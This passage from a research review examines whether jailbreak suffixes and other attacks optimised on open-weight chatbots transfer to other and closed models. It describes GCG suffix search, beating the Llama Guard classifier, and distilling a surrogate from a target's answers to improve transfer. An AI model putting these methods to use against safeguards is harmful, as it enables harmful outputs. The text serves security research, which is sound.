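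Some attacks on Claude may also have failed because Anthropic's chat website, though not its API, seemed to screen messages before the model saw them. "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" argues that such a filter was unlikely to hold for long, because attackers of image models had always been able to defeat the detector and the model together.

By December 2023, Kolter leaned towards a broader explanation, that every developer trains on much the same text from the internet, but said of the cause that "we actually don't know". Kolter dismissed similar architecture as a cause, and thought distillation might contribute but couldn't explain the success on models unrelated to ChatGPT. The shared-text explanation applies the argument about non-robust features to language. A string that looks like noise to a person may carry meaning that helps a model predict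 text, and models that learn from similar text will pick up the same meaning.

Some suffixes contained readable fragments, including an instruction about how to begin the reply. Such fragments seemed more common when the suffix was optimised over more requests and more models, though this was an impression, not a measurement. Kolter also noticed that the search kept finding a phrase that people had already used in handwritten jailbreaks. These observations offer some support for the idea that part of a suffix works because models read it as an instruction. That would help explain transfer, since all chatbots learn to follow instructions. But not every suffix had such fragments, and nobody had shown that the readable parts made the suffixes work.

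### Open weights and the developers' response

If closed models share their flaws with open ones, keeping the weights secret gives limited protection. Metz (2023), reporting on the paper for the *New York Times*, connected it to a dispute over Meta's recent decision to let anyone use its language models. Critics feared that this would spread powerful AI with few controls. Meta replied that openness would speed up progress and help people understand the risks, and supporters of open releases added that tight control by a few companies stifles competition. The paper gave the critics a new argument, because an open release now seemed to put other companies' products at risk too.

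The authors had not expected their suffixes to work on closed systems. Somesh Jha, who had worked on the 2016 substitute-model attacks, told Metz that the paper was "a game changer" that could force the industry to rethink its safeguards.

Zou and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected the printed examples to stop working. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all said publicly that they were working on stronger protections. Developers can easily block a known string, but anyone with the method can generate a new one, and Zou and colleagues said on their project page that it was unclear whether developers could ever fully fix the problem.

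Kolter believed that the companies' first fixes blocked only the exact string that had appeared in press coverage, probably because so many people were trying it. Around October 2023, the attacks stopped working on ChatGPT for a while. The chatbot would begin to answer, then break off and decline. Kolter suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs, and had later removed it because it interfered with ordinary use. He could not confirm this. By December, the suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 about half the time.

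Anthropic appeared to do more. According to Kolter, Claude 1 had also received whatever protected Claude 2, and had become much more robust than when the team tested it. The 47.9% figure for Claude 1 was therefore out of date within months, though the team could still break Claude 1 with some manual work.

Safeguard classifiers can have the same weakness as the models they protect. When Meta released one called Llama Guard in December 2023, Kolter and colleagues ran GCG on it the same day and found a string that made it label harmful requests as safe. This was a white-box attack because they had the classifier's weights, so it doesn't show that a string optimized on other models would get past a classifier whose weights are private.

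### What the authors say in 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since retired the commercial models in the table. The 2023 rates are evidence that transfer to closed chatbots was possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would work on a current system. Even on models from that period, other researchers, including Meade and colleagues, had trouble reproducing such high transfer rates.

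Kolter and another co-author, Matt Fredrikson, later founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws and sells protection against attacks. They know the field well but also have a commercial interest in how serious the problem looks. In September 2026 Fredrikson discussed the small-model attacks in a CyberScoop podcast interview, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*. The programme's summary mentions jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The phrase is in the past tense and doesn't mention a current model, so it fits the 2023 results and isn't evidence of a new success.

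The researchers' recent statements emphasize the persistence of jailbreaks more than their transfer. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, by Metz and Hsu, quotes Fredrikson as saying in May 2026 that safeguards "remain a challenge and likely will for some time". The article also gives another reason to expect shared flaws, since the leading companies all use the same basic techniques to train their models to refuse. It describes how Italian researchers got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing requests as poetry. This suggests a common weakness, although reusing a style across models is a looser kind of transfer than reusing a fixed string. Anthropic responded that its protections are layered and that getting past one does not get an attacker past the rest.

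In June 2026, in Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, Kolter argued that making a model bigger doesn't by itself make it better at resisting attacks. He said models are improving because developers explicitly train them to resist. Fredrikson pointed to a comparison of AI agents in which a model's score on a hard science test was a poor predictor of how often attackers could hijack it. On this view, safety training might protect a large target but size alone would not, which is what one would expect if flaws are widely shared.

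Kolter also warned of "correlated failures", in which one attack could affect many products at once because so many people use the same few models and agents. An attack can spread this way without transferring between models, since every affected product may run the same one.

Gray Swan now trains specialised attacker models, and Kolter told Latent Space that these find more successful attacks than human testers do. Fredrikson was surprised, though, by how well a couple of models held up in a contest to hijack web-browsing agents. Contestants found only a handful of attacks that worked on those models.

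According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a summary of an interview with Adam Gleave of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, gibberish suffixes still work, but attacks built with a surrogate model's weights transfer less well than they did in 2023. The summary attributes this to companies' private training methods, which have diverged. Attackers have turned instead to methods that adapt to the target model's replies.

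## The case that transfer is unreliable against safety-trained models

The 2023 results showed that a suffix made on one chatbot can work on another. To test whether attackers could rely on this, Meade and colleagues repeated the attack in 2024 on a wider range of open-weight models. They found that suffixes rarely worked on models with one kind of safety training.

### Sixty-three suffixes

The researchers chose 13 chatbots with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Six (two versions each of Llama 2, Google's Gemma and Starling) had gone through preference optimisation for safety, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the comparisons are used to train a scoring model, and the chatbot learns to earn high scores from it. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the chatbot learns directly from the comparisons.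 The other seven, including Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala, had no such safety training. Vicuna and Koala had learned to refuse by imitating the replies of larger chatbots, a form of supervised fine-tuning.

Meade and colleagues used GCG to make 63 suffixes, three for each of 21 surrogates or groups of surrogates. AdvBench is repetitive (25 of its requests mention a bomb), so they took 25 requests from a more varied subset. They used Llama Guard to judge the replies because they considered the 2023 paper's check for typical refusal phrases too brittle. They scored each suffix only by how much it raised the attack success rate.

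The first experiments used the surrogates from 2023: Vicuna-7B alone, two Vicunas together, and two Vicunas with two Guanacos. Some of these suffixes worked on MPT-7B, and some of those made only on Vicuna worked on Guanaco-7B. Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and the newer Starling answered none of the plain AdvBench requests, and they still answered none when the suffixes were added. Nine suffixes were tried on 25 requests each, so all 225 attempts per model failed. The test favoured the attacker, because the suffixes had been optimized on the same 25 requests.

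The researchers then used the six preference-trained models as surrogates, alone and in pairs, and again found no consistent transfer. No suffix worked reliably on either Llama 2 model unless the search had included that model. Even suffixes made on one size of Llama 2 did not work reliably on the other.

This second experiment is weaker evidence about transfer than it looks, because GCG often failed on the surrogate too. The three suffixes made on Llama-2-13B raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points, and two of them got no harmful answers from it. Almost no inputs would qualify for a transfer rate limited to those that worked on the surrogate. The experiment shows that it is hard to create attacks using these models, but not whether a successful attack on one would transfer to another. The Vicuna results don't have this problem, since GCG works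 well on Vicuna.

Meade and colleagues objected to the belief that GCG suffixes transfer dependably, not to the 2023 measurements. They used "unreliable" to mean that most runs of GCG failed to find a good suffix, and "inconsistent" to mean that suffixes from a given set of surrogates failed on most other models. They did not rule out transfer to preference-trained models, writing that "we do not claim non-existence of triggers that transfer." They reproduced several of the open-model results and, using the 2023 paper's phrase check, the transfer to GPT-3.5. They saw little transfer to GPT-4. They gave the closed models less weight because OpenAI could have blocked such suffixes or added filters without telling anyone.

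GPT-3.5 is an exception, because adversarial suffixes still worked on it even though OpenAI trained it with RLHF. Preference optimisation therefore can't be enough by itself to stop transfer.

### Refusing and resisting

To test whether models that refuse more harmful requests are harder to attack, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned three models from the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training. They trained the first on conversations with replies written by the official Llama 2 chatbot, the second on a general set of instructions with 2,000 safety examples mixed in, and the third on examples that a base model had written under a few human guidelines.

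All three models refused most harmful requests. Across five tests, the copy of the official chatbot gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time on average, and the other two did so 2.1% and 4.8% of the time. The official chatbot itself averaged 0%, and the newer Starling averaged 1.0%. But GCG run directly on the three models found effective suffixes within the first few steps, while the official chatbot was much slower and harder to break. Suffixes made on other models also transferred more often to fine-tuned models than to preference-trained ones.

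The copy is the most informative case because it started from the same raw model as the official chatbot and learned to refuse the same sort of request, yet didn't inherit the chatbot's resistance to suffixes. A developer therefore can't judge how exposed a model is to transferred attacks by counting its refusals of plain requests. The copy may lack this resistance because imitation only gives a model examples of what to write, whereas comparisons also teach it which replies to avoid. Meade and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the official Llama 2 chatbot differed from their models in the amount of safety training as well as the method, so the experiment doesn't isolate preference optimisation as the cause.

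*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), a later paper about a defence, also found large differences between targets. The researchers made 2,000 GCG attacks using 20 open-weight models, and about 36% of the transferred attacks worked on an undefended Mistral-7B. In a second test, with different requests and five surrogates, the rate was 11.8% on Mistral and 5.3% across all five target models. These figures are probably less inflated than most, because the researchers checked successes by hand and threw out replies with no usable content.

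### Why a suffix may fit only its surrogate

GCG keeps whatever token swaps lower the surrogate's loss. Some of the improvement comes from weaknesses that other models share, and some from peculiarities of the surrogate's weights. GCG selects for both without distinguishing between them, so it overfits to the surrogate.

A simple model shows how much of the improvement might be lost. Suppose a suffix lowers the surrogate's loss by $c+d$, where $c$ is the effect it would have on any model and $d$ is peculiar to the surrogate. If $c$ and $d$ vary independently among the candidate suffixes, with normal distributions centred on zero and variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$, then a suffix that lowers the surrogate's loss by $x$ has an expected shared effect of

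$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid c+d=x] = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_d^2}\,x.$$

If shared effects make up a fifth of the variance, a suffix that lowers the surrogate's loss by 10 will lower another model's by only 2 on average. That might be enough to make a chatbot with weak safety training comply, but a more robust one might still refuse.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, looked for overfitting inside the models. They prompted a model to name the intent of a request, removed one word at a time, and measured how much its prediction changed. The more the prediction changed, the larger the removed word's share of the model's "focus". In their example, a request for help building a bomb, all five words had about the same share in the raw Llama-2-7B. In the safety-trained version, "bomb" had 37% and "build" had 21%.

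When the researchers added a GCG suffix optimized on that safety-trained model, the suffix received 63% of the model's focus and each word of the request only 7% or 8%. The model no longer picked out the dangerous words, and it complied. On Llama-2-13B, the same suffix received only 35%, the words of the request regained some of the focus, and the model refused. Swapping the two halves of the suffix cut its share on the original model from 63% to 40%. The suffix's effect therefore depended on the exact order of its tokens as well as on the model's weights, as one would expect of an overfitted string.

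This measure doesn't explain everything. The larger model's focus on the text PAIR had added to the same request also fell, from 67% to 43%, almost as big a drop as for the suffix. Yet PAIR's prompts got past Llama-2-13B's refusals on 56.2% of AdvBench requests, while GCG's suffixes did so on only 1.4%. Many of the PAIR replies were fairly harmless, so the real gap is smaller.

In Lin and colleagues' other results, transfer depended on the target as well as the suffix. They generated GCG suffixes on Llama-2-7B and tested them on other models. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that each target did not refuse, as measured by refusal phrases, and the average harmfulness of its replies, which GPT-3.5 scored from 1 to 5.

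| Target | Not refused | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.4% | 1.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 1.05 |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3% | 3.23 |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 1.80 |
| o1-preview | 43.3% | 1.53 |

Vicuna-13B and Meta's chatbot Llama-2-13B were trained from the same base model. If the suffixes had simply overfitted to Llama-2-7B, they should have failed on both. Instead they got past Vicuna on almost every request but hardly ever got past Llama-2-13B. An overfitted suffix is weaker, but it may still work against a model with little resistance. The low harmfulness scores for GPT-4 and o1-preview also suggest that many replies without a refusal phrase gave little real help.

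Further evidence of overfitting comes from *Snare* (2026), which tested suffixes on versions of their own surrogates altered with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Suffixes that often worked on the original model never worked on the adapted version. If such a small change can disable a suffix, transfer to a separately trained model seems unlikely. But *Snare* is about a defence, and an effective defence could also explain the zero success rate, so the result doesn't show how much a change to the weights would matter if it weren't meant to block attacks.

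### How suffixes take over the start of a reply

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traces how a jailbreak suffix acts on a model. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the model's reply should begin. The model prepares the start of its reply at these chat-template tokens. It does this using attention, which lets one token's internal representation take in information from earlier tokens.

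The researchers made 1,200 suffixes on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and tried them on 741 harmful requests. They then took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the chat-template tokens, which made nearly all of them fail. Blocking the suffix's influence on later tokens stopped them only occasionally. In the reverse experiment, the researchers copied the attention results at the chat-template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one, which usually made the failed attack work.

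At these tokens, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the effect of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the influence of the harmful request almost disappeared. The suffixes that worked on the most requests tended to have the largest effect (a rank correlation of 0.55 in the most informative layer). Reducing the strongest 1% of these attention links to a tenth of their strength cut the attack success rate on a difficult test set from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1.

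Ben-Tov and colleagues studied whether suffixes work across requests and didn't test transfer between models, but their findings suggest a reason transfer could fail. A suffix has to capture attention through one model's particular weights and at its particular template tokens, and other families have different weights and often different templates. However, the same defence worked on three families, so the weakness itself seems to be common, though the strings that trigger it may differ between models.

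Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, reached a similar picture by another route. Kolter, who worked on the 2023 attack, is a coauthor. They made 10,000 suffixes on each of four small models and looked at each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. If $v$ is that direction, and $a$ and $a'$ are the activations without and with the suffix, the suffix pushes the model away from refusal by

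$$\Delta = \langle a, v\rangle - \langle a', v\rangle.$$

When a suffix's push was one standard deviation stronger, its odds of working on requests it wasn't made for were about 4 times as high on Llama 3.2 and about 35 times as high on Llama 2. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 sometimes worked on Qwen 2.5, which is easier to jailbreak, but suffixes made on Qwen almost never worked on Llama. This difference suggests that transfer depends on more than how much two models have in common, since similarity alone should make it about equally likely in both directions.

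### Better attacks, more surrogates and more tries

These failures could reflect a weak attack rather than a lack of shared flaws. GCG is an early method, Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and many of their searches on preference-trained models never found a working suffix. Later methods do better, but mostly on targets that were already easy. *TAO-Attack* (2026) used an improved search to build one suffix on Vicuna-7B. The suffix worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low, though higher than those of older methods.

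Using several surrogates should also help, as it did with image classifiers. In the simple model above, averaging the loss over $k$ unrelated surrogates replaces $\sigma_d^2$ with $\sigma_d^2/k$, so four surrogates would raise the shared part of the improvement from a fifth to a half. Closely related surrogates, such as two sizes of Vicuna, would help less. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), adding surrogates with different tokenizers raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0%. The attack still failed on nearly four requests in five, and GPT-4 dates from 2023.

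The best reply is that an attacker may need only one success. Averages hide the best suffixes. When Meade and colleagues repeated a 2023 experiment on Llama-2-7B, the best of three suffixes worked on 84.6% of the requests used to make it, compared with an average of 50.0%. An attacker can discard the weaker suffixes without contacting the target. Attackers can also generate suffixes in bulk. *SALSA* (2026) trained a generator on suffixes from three open-weight models, and the suffixes it produced had a 99% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper takes this as evidence of a "shared adversarial structure". But an earlier generator reached only 22% on the newer GPT-4o, and its results there depended heavily on which models its training suffixes came from.

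The benefit of repeated attempts depends on why most of them fail. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 35 attempts would give the attacker slightly better than even odds. If the 2% came from a few requests that the target is poorly defended against, trying more suffixes would help little with the other requests. The 2023 results on GPT-4 were closer to the second case, since different suffixes tended to succeed on the same requests. Repeated attempts also make a transfer attack easier to detect, since a company that receives dozens of gibberish strings from one account may notice and block it.

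Tests of gibberish suffixes on newer closed models mostly support Meade and colleagues. In Hofer and colleagues' agent tests, for example, suffixes made on a small Qwen3 model succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though one version reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Results for other attacks are more mixed. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) compared several methods, including PAIR and TAP. Seven existing attacks succeeded on 4% to 43% of requests to GPT-4.1 but on none to GPT-5. The paper's own best attack, which tries to preserve the meaning of the request, succeeded on 46.67% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 18.67% to GPT-5. GPT-5 was therefore still vulnerable to transferred attacks, but an attack's success on GPT-4.1 did not reliably predict its success on GPT-5.

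Attacks in ordinary language can transfer better than optimised suffixes. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 invented conversations that had drawn the most harmful kind of answer from gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and replayed them unchanged on closed models. They transferred at high rates to OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini and to Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They were much less successful on Anthropic's models, drawing seriously harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.7 in seven of the 40 cases and from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in six. Meade and colleagues' conclusion about optimised suffixes therefore doesn't extend to every kind of jailbreak. Even with readable attacks, though, success on OpenAI's and Google's models was a poor guide to success on Anthropic's.

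## The case that transfer follows similarity between models

Suffixes made on Vicuna worked on ChatGPT in 2023 but failed completely on Gemma and Starling in 2024. Angell and colleagues think such mixed results follow a pattern in which a jailbreak will probably transfer if it works strongly on the surrogate and the target represents text in much the same way. If they are right, an attacker could predict which attacks will transfer and improve the odds by making the surrogate more like the target.

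### How strongly a jailbreak works

The researchers took 33 jailbreak strategies from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and applied each to 313 harmful requests. The strategies include role-play, appeals to authority, ciphers and ready-made GCG suffixes. They sent the resulting 10,329 inputs to 20 open-weight chatbots from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each chatbot answered each input ten times, producing about two million replies.

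A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). From the ten scores $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$, the researchers calculated the jailbreak's strength and its success on that chatbot:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j, \qquad \text{success} = \max_j s_j.$$

Strength reflects how reliably the jailbreak works, while success is the score of the most harmful of ten replies. If a chatbot refuses nine times and gives a complete harmful answer once, the strength is 0.1 and the success is 1. The two often differ because chatbots are inconsistent. For nearly one input in five, the same chatbot gave one reply that scored 0 and another that scored 1, so a test with a single reply could have produced either score.

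### How alike two models are

Two models can have different tokenizers and different numbers of internal activations, so there is no direct way to compare their activations one by one. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts each model treats as alike. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the last token, 80% of the way through its layers. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations. Drawing an arrow from each instruction to each of its neighbours gives a graph $G$ for each model, and the similarity of models $A$ and $B$ is the number of arrows in both graphs divided by the number in at least one:

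$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

This invented example has five prompts with one neighbour each. Model A tends to group texts by form and model B by subject.

| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model A | Nearest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Poem about rain | Song about summer | Report about rain |
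| Song about summer | Poem about rain | Poem about rain |
| Report about rain | Poem about rain | Poem about rain |

The models agree on four arrows and disagree on the poem's neighbour, which makes six different arrows in total, so the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. This is lower than the 80% of neighbours they share because the disagreement adds two arrows to the total. In general, if two models share a fraction $s$ of their neighbours, their similarity is $s/(2-s)$. A similarity of 0.28 therefore means that the models share about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours on average, and 0.42 means about 59.

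The measure comes from work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models converge on a shared way of representing the world as they become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that several other similarity measures give higher scores to models with more activations per layer, even when the models are unrelated. Searching for the best match among many pairs of layers also inflates the scores of deep models.

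Neither problem affects Angell and colleagues' measure much. Two unrelated models of any size would share only about 1% of their neighbours at these settings, and the researchers compared models at one fixed depth instead of searching for the best match for each pair. But they chose that depth, 80%, because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship between similarity and transfer look somewhat stronger than it is.

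After Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, the apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared, but models still agreed on which inputs are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. The scores also depend on settings such as the number of neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the overlap rises to 100% as that number approaches the size of the whole set. A similarity of 0.42 is therefore only meaningful next to other scores from the same test.

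### Predicting which jailbreaks transfer

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues tested whether a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target, counting a success when the best of ten replies scored at least 0.5. They measured this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a standard measure of ranking. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that failed, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

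AUROC measures how well an attack's strength on the surrogate predicts whether it will work on the target. It doesn't measure the transfer rate, which is the share of attacks successful on the surrogate that also work on the target. Suppose 50 of 100 inputs jailbreak the surrogate. If only the 40 strongest work on one target and only the two strongest work on another, the transfer rates are 80% and 4%. The AUROC is 1 for both targets because the surrogate ranks every success above every failure. If a third target complies with 90 of the 100 inputs, regardless of their strength on the surrogate, its transfer rate is near 90% and its AUROC is near 0.5.

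Across the 380 ordered pairs of models, AUROC tended to rise with similarity. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but AUROC varied widely among less similar pairs and was high for some of them. High similarity was therefore enough for predictable transfer in this sample, but it wasn't necessary. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the relationship was tighter and more linear.

The researchers averaged the two directions of transfer for each pair of models, leaving 190 values. These all come from the same 20 models, so the sample is effectively smaller than 190. Only six models had at least 14 billion parameters, so the tighter relationship among them is based on 15 pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Averaging also hides one-way transfer, which Ball and colleagues found between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5.

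In a February 2026 talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that the models "loosely" followed the expected pattern and that similarity might be a proxy for the real cause of transfer. Pairs from the same family were more similar than pairs from different families, but models in a family may also share safety training. That training could make them fail on the same jailbreaks even if it has little effect on how they represent ordinary instructions.

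A listener at the talk objected that a model before and after refusal training would represent text almost identically but refuse very different requests. The listener suggested measuring similarity on harmful and borderline prompts. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a harder test, so a correlation found on them is stronger evidence, but accepted that someone could construct a counterexample.

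Earlier experiments come close to providing a counterexample. Lin and colleagues' suffixes, made on Llama-2-7B, usually got past Vicuna-13B's refusals but hardly ever got past Llama-2-13B's. Nobody has measured how similar these models are by the neighbour test, but Vicuna-13B seems unlikely to be closer to Llama-2-7B than Llama-2-13B is. Neither similarity nor AUROC captures how well a target resists attacks, so this account can't predict how many attacks will get through.

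The evidence on attack strength is more consistent. Ball and colleagues studied different attacks with a different method, and found that the suffix property most strongly linked to transfer was how far the suffix pushes a model away from refusal. Meade and colleagues' failure to transfer suffixes from the larger Llama 2 to the smaller one also fits this finding, since most of those suffixes were weak even on the larger model.

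### Role-play and ciphers

The published version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026) also compared types of jailbreak. Persona-style prompts, which set up a role or an invented situation, transferred far more often than ciphers, which encode or garble the request. The researchers think prompts in ordinary language work through representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

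A cipher may transfer poorly to a less capable model simply because that model doesn't understand it, even if it has the same weakness. Angell showed in the talk how a garbled request can fail this way, using a prompt with its vowels removed. The chatbot misread the request and gave harmless advice about remote access to computers rather than refusing. Gibberish suffixes also transferred less well than persona prompts.

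*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* offers some support for this view. In its experiments on models that process both images and text, attacks on internal vectors transferred only if the models' internal geometries were sufficiently aligned.

### Making a surrogate more like its target

A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to change similarity directly. They trained three student models to imitate teachers from other families. Each student was the surrogate and its teacher was the target.

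| Teacher (target) | Student (surrogate) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.2 3B |
| Gemma-2 27B | Qwen-2.5 14B |

The researchers fine-tuned the students on their teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Because fine-tuning can weaken a chatbot's safety training, they added 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests. Like an attacker trying to avoid detection, they sent the teacher no harmful requests during this training.

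The similarity between Gemma-2 27B and its student rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and it rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. Most of the increase came early in training. When the researchers distilled a model into a smaller one from the same family, similarity hardly changed. They suggest that models in the same family are already about as similar as their capacity allows, since developers often train the smaller versions on the same data or on a larger version's outputs.

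The researchers then selected the jailbreaks whose strength on the student exceeded a threshold and averaged their success on the teacher. With the fixed set of 10,329 inputs, this average rose during distillation for all three pairs at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. Angell described the gains as "a little bit marginal" for the smaller models and larger for the biggest pair.

Distillation changed the student but not the teacher, so the same inputs worked on the teacher before and after, apart from random variation in its replies. Distillation could raise the transfer rate only by changing which inputs counted as strong on the student. Suppose 100 inputs are strong on the student at first and 30 of them work on the teacher. If the student then learns to resist 40 inputs that do not work on the teacher, the transfer rate rises from 30% to 50%, but the same 30 inputs succeed. The attacker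 wastes fewer attempts on the teacher because the student is now a better guide to what will work.

Something like this happened with one well-known persona prompt, which had an average strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen-2.5 7B but worked poorly on Llama-3.1 8B. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen became much more resistant to the prompt. Angell presented this as an interesting single case, and the gap between models was unusually large for this prompt.

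A second experiment tested whether distillation also improves new attacks. The researchers ran GCG on each student before and after distillation, then tried both sets of suffixes on the teacher. Suffixes from the distilled students transferred better in all three pairs. The gain was small for the smallest models, but Angell put it at almost 50% for a larger pair and more for the largest. The comparison covers only suffixes that worked on the student, so selection could again explain part of the gain. Even so, this experiment is the best evidence that an attacker can build a better surrogate from a target's ordinary answers.

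### Did similarity cause the improvement?

Training changed more than the students' similarity to their teachers. Similarity jumped early and levelled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different course, which suggests that similarity was not the whole cause. Angell and colleagues attribute the mismatch to having measured similarity at only one layer, whereas a jailbreak depends on the whole model.

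Fine-tuning alone can also change how a model refuses. Angell said that training on the harmless answers without the added refusals would completely break a student's safety training. Adding refusals doesn't always prevent such damage. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini to protect them against jailbreaks in several languages, but found that the training made them less safe.

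A student might also pick up its teacher's tendency to refuse or comply through subtle patterns in harmless text, which researchers call subliminal learning. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with teachers whose refusals they had weakened by altering their internal activations. Each student started as an unaltered copy of the same chatbot and learned only from answers to harmless prompts. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model answered when the teacher's refusals were weakest.

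| Model | Weakened teacher | Its student | Student of a normal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 97 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 92 | 60 | 6 |

The last column is a control for fine-tuning itself. The students in that column answered barely more harmful requests than their teachers did, so the rest of the increase must have come from the weakened teachers' text. But Konig and colleagues used teachers and students with the same starting weights, and earlier work suggests that subliminal learning may fail between different base models. Angell and colleagues' pairs came from different families, so subliminal learning might explain little of their result.

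Angell and colleagues had no comparable control. One could train the same student on a third model's harmless answers, with the same added refusals, and then test attacks developed on that student against the original target. If those attacks transferred just as well, fine-tuning would explain the improvement rather than the student's resemblance to the target. When someone at the talk asked whether the persona case came from the teacher or from the fine-tuning, Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to tell.

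The attempts at distillation within a family show that fine-tuning doesn't automatically raise similarity, which slightly supports the paper's claim. But the experiment used only three pairs and one training setup, so it supports a narrower claim than the title suggests. A surrogate trained on a target's harmless answers can produce attacks that transfer better, and greater similarity is a plausible but unproven reason.

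### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

All 20 models in the study had open weights. The similarity measure needs a model's internal activations, so an outsider can't use it to choose the best surrogate for a closed model. Distillation needs only the target's answers to ordinary questions, and any customer can collect those answers, but Angell and colleagues did not try it on a closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones.

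*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on how closely open and closed models match. The researchers, at Meta, asked when studying an open model can explain the behaviour of a closed one. They compared eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on ordinary classification tasks, mainly answering 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages.

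For each question, they calculated how strongly the model favoured one answer,

$$\ell = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}),$$

using probabilities that some closed services provide. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much $\ell$ changed. Two models can agree on the answers, meaning their values of $\ell$ rise and fall together across questions. They can also agree on the reasons, meaning that the same deletions change $\ell$ in both. The second kind of agreement is closer to what a transferred attack needs, because an attacker edits the input and relies on the target to react as the surrogate did. It resembles the gradient alignment that researchers measured in image classifiers.

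Models agreed more on answers than on reasons, as measured by the effects of deleting sentences. The typical squared correlation between two models was 0.72 for answers and 0.45 for these effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the effects of deleting single words, it was 0.17. Repeated measurements of the same effects agreed at 0.91 or better, so noise can't account for the gap. Part of the agreement on answers came from both models being right. Among questions with the same correct answer, models agreed on answers only about as much as on reasons.

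Chlenski and colleagues also examined attention and activations in the five models they could run themselves. Attention fell on much the same parts of the prompt across models, with a typical squared correlation of 0.90. But attention in one model explained less than 1% of the variation in how deletions affected another. A deletion also changed two models' activations by similar amounts (0.84), but the shift towards one answer or the other was much less similar (0.20).

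This is a reason for caution about the similarity account, since two models can be similar internally and still respond differently to the same edit. It doesn't refute the account, because Chlenski and colleagues did not test the neighbour measure, and their edits removed text from ordinary questions instead of adding text designed to defeat refusals. Their method needs only the probabilities of a few possible answers, so someone looking for a surrogate could use it as a partial substitute for the neighbour measure.

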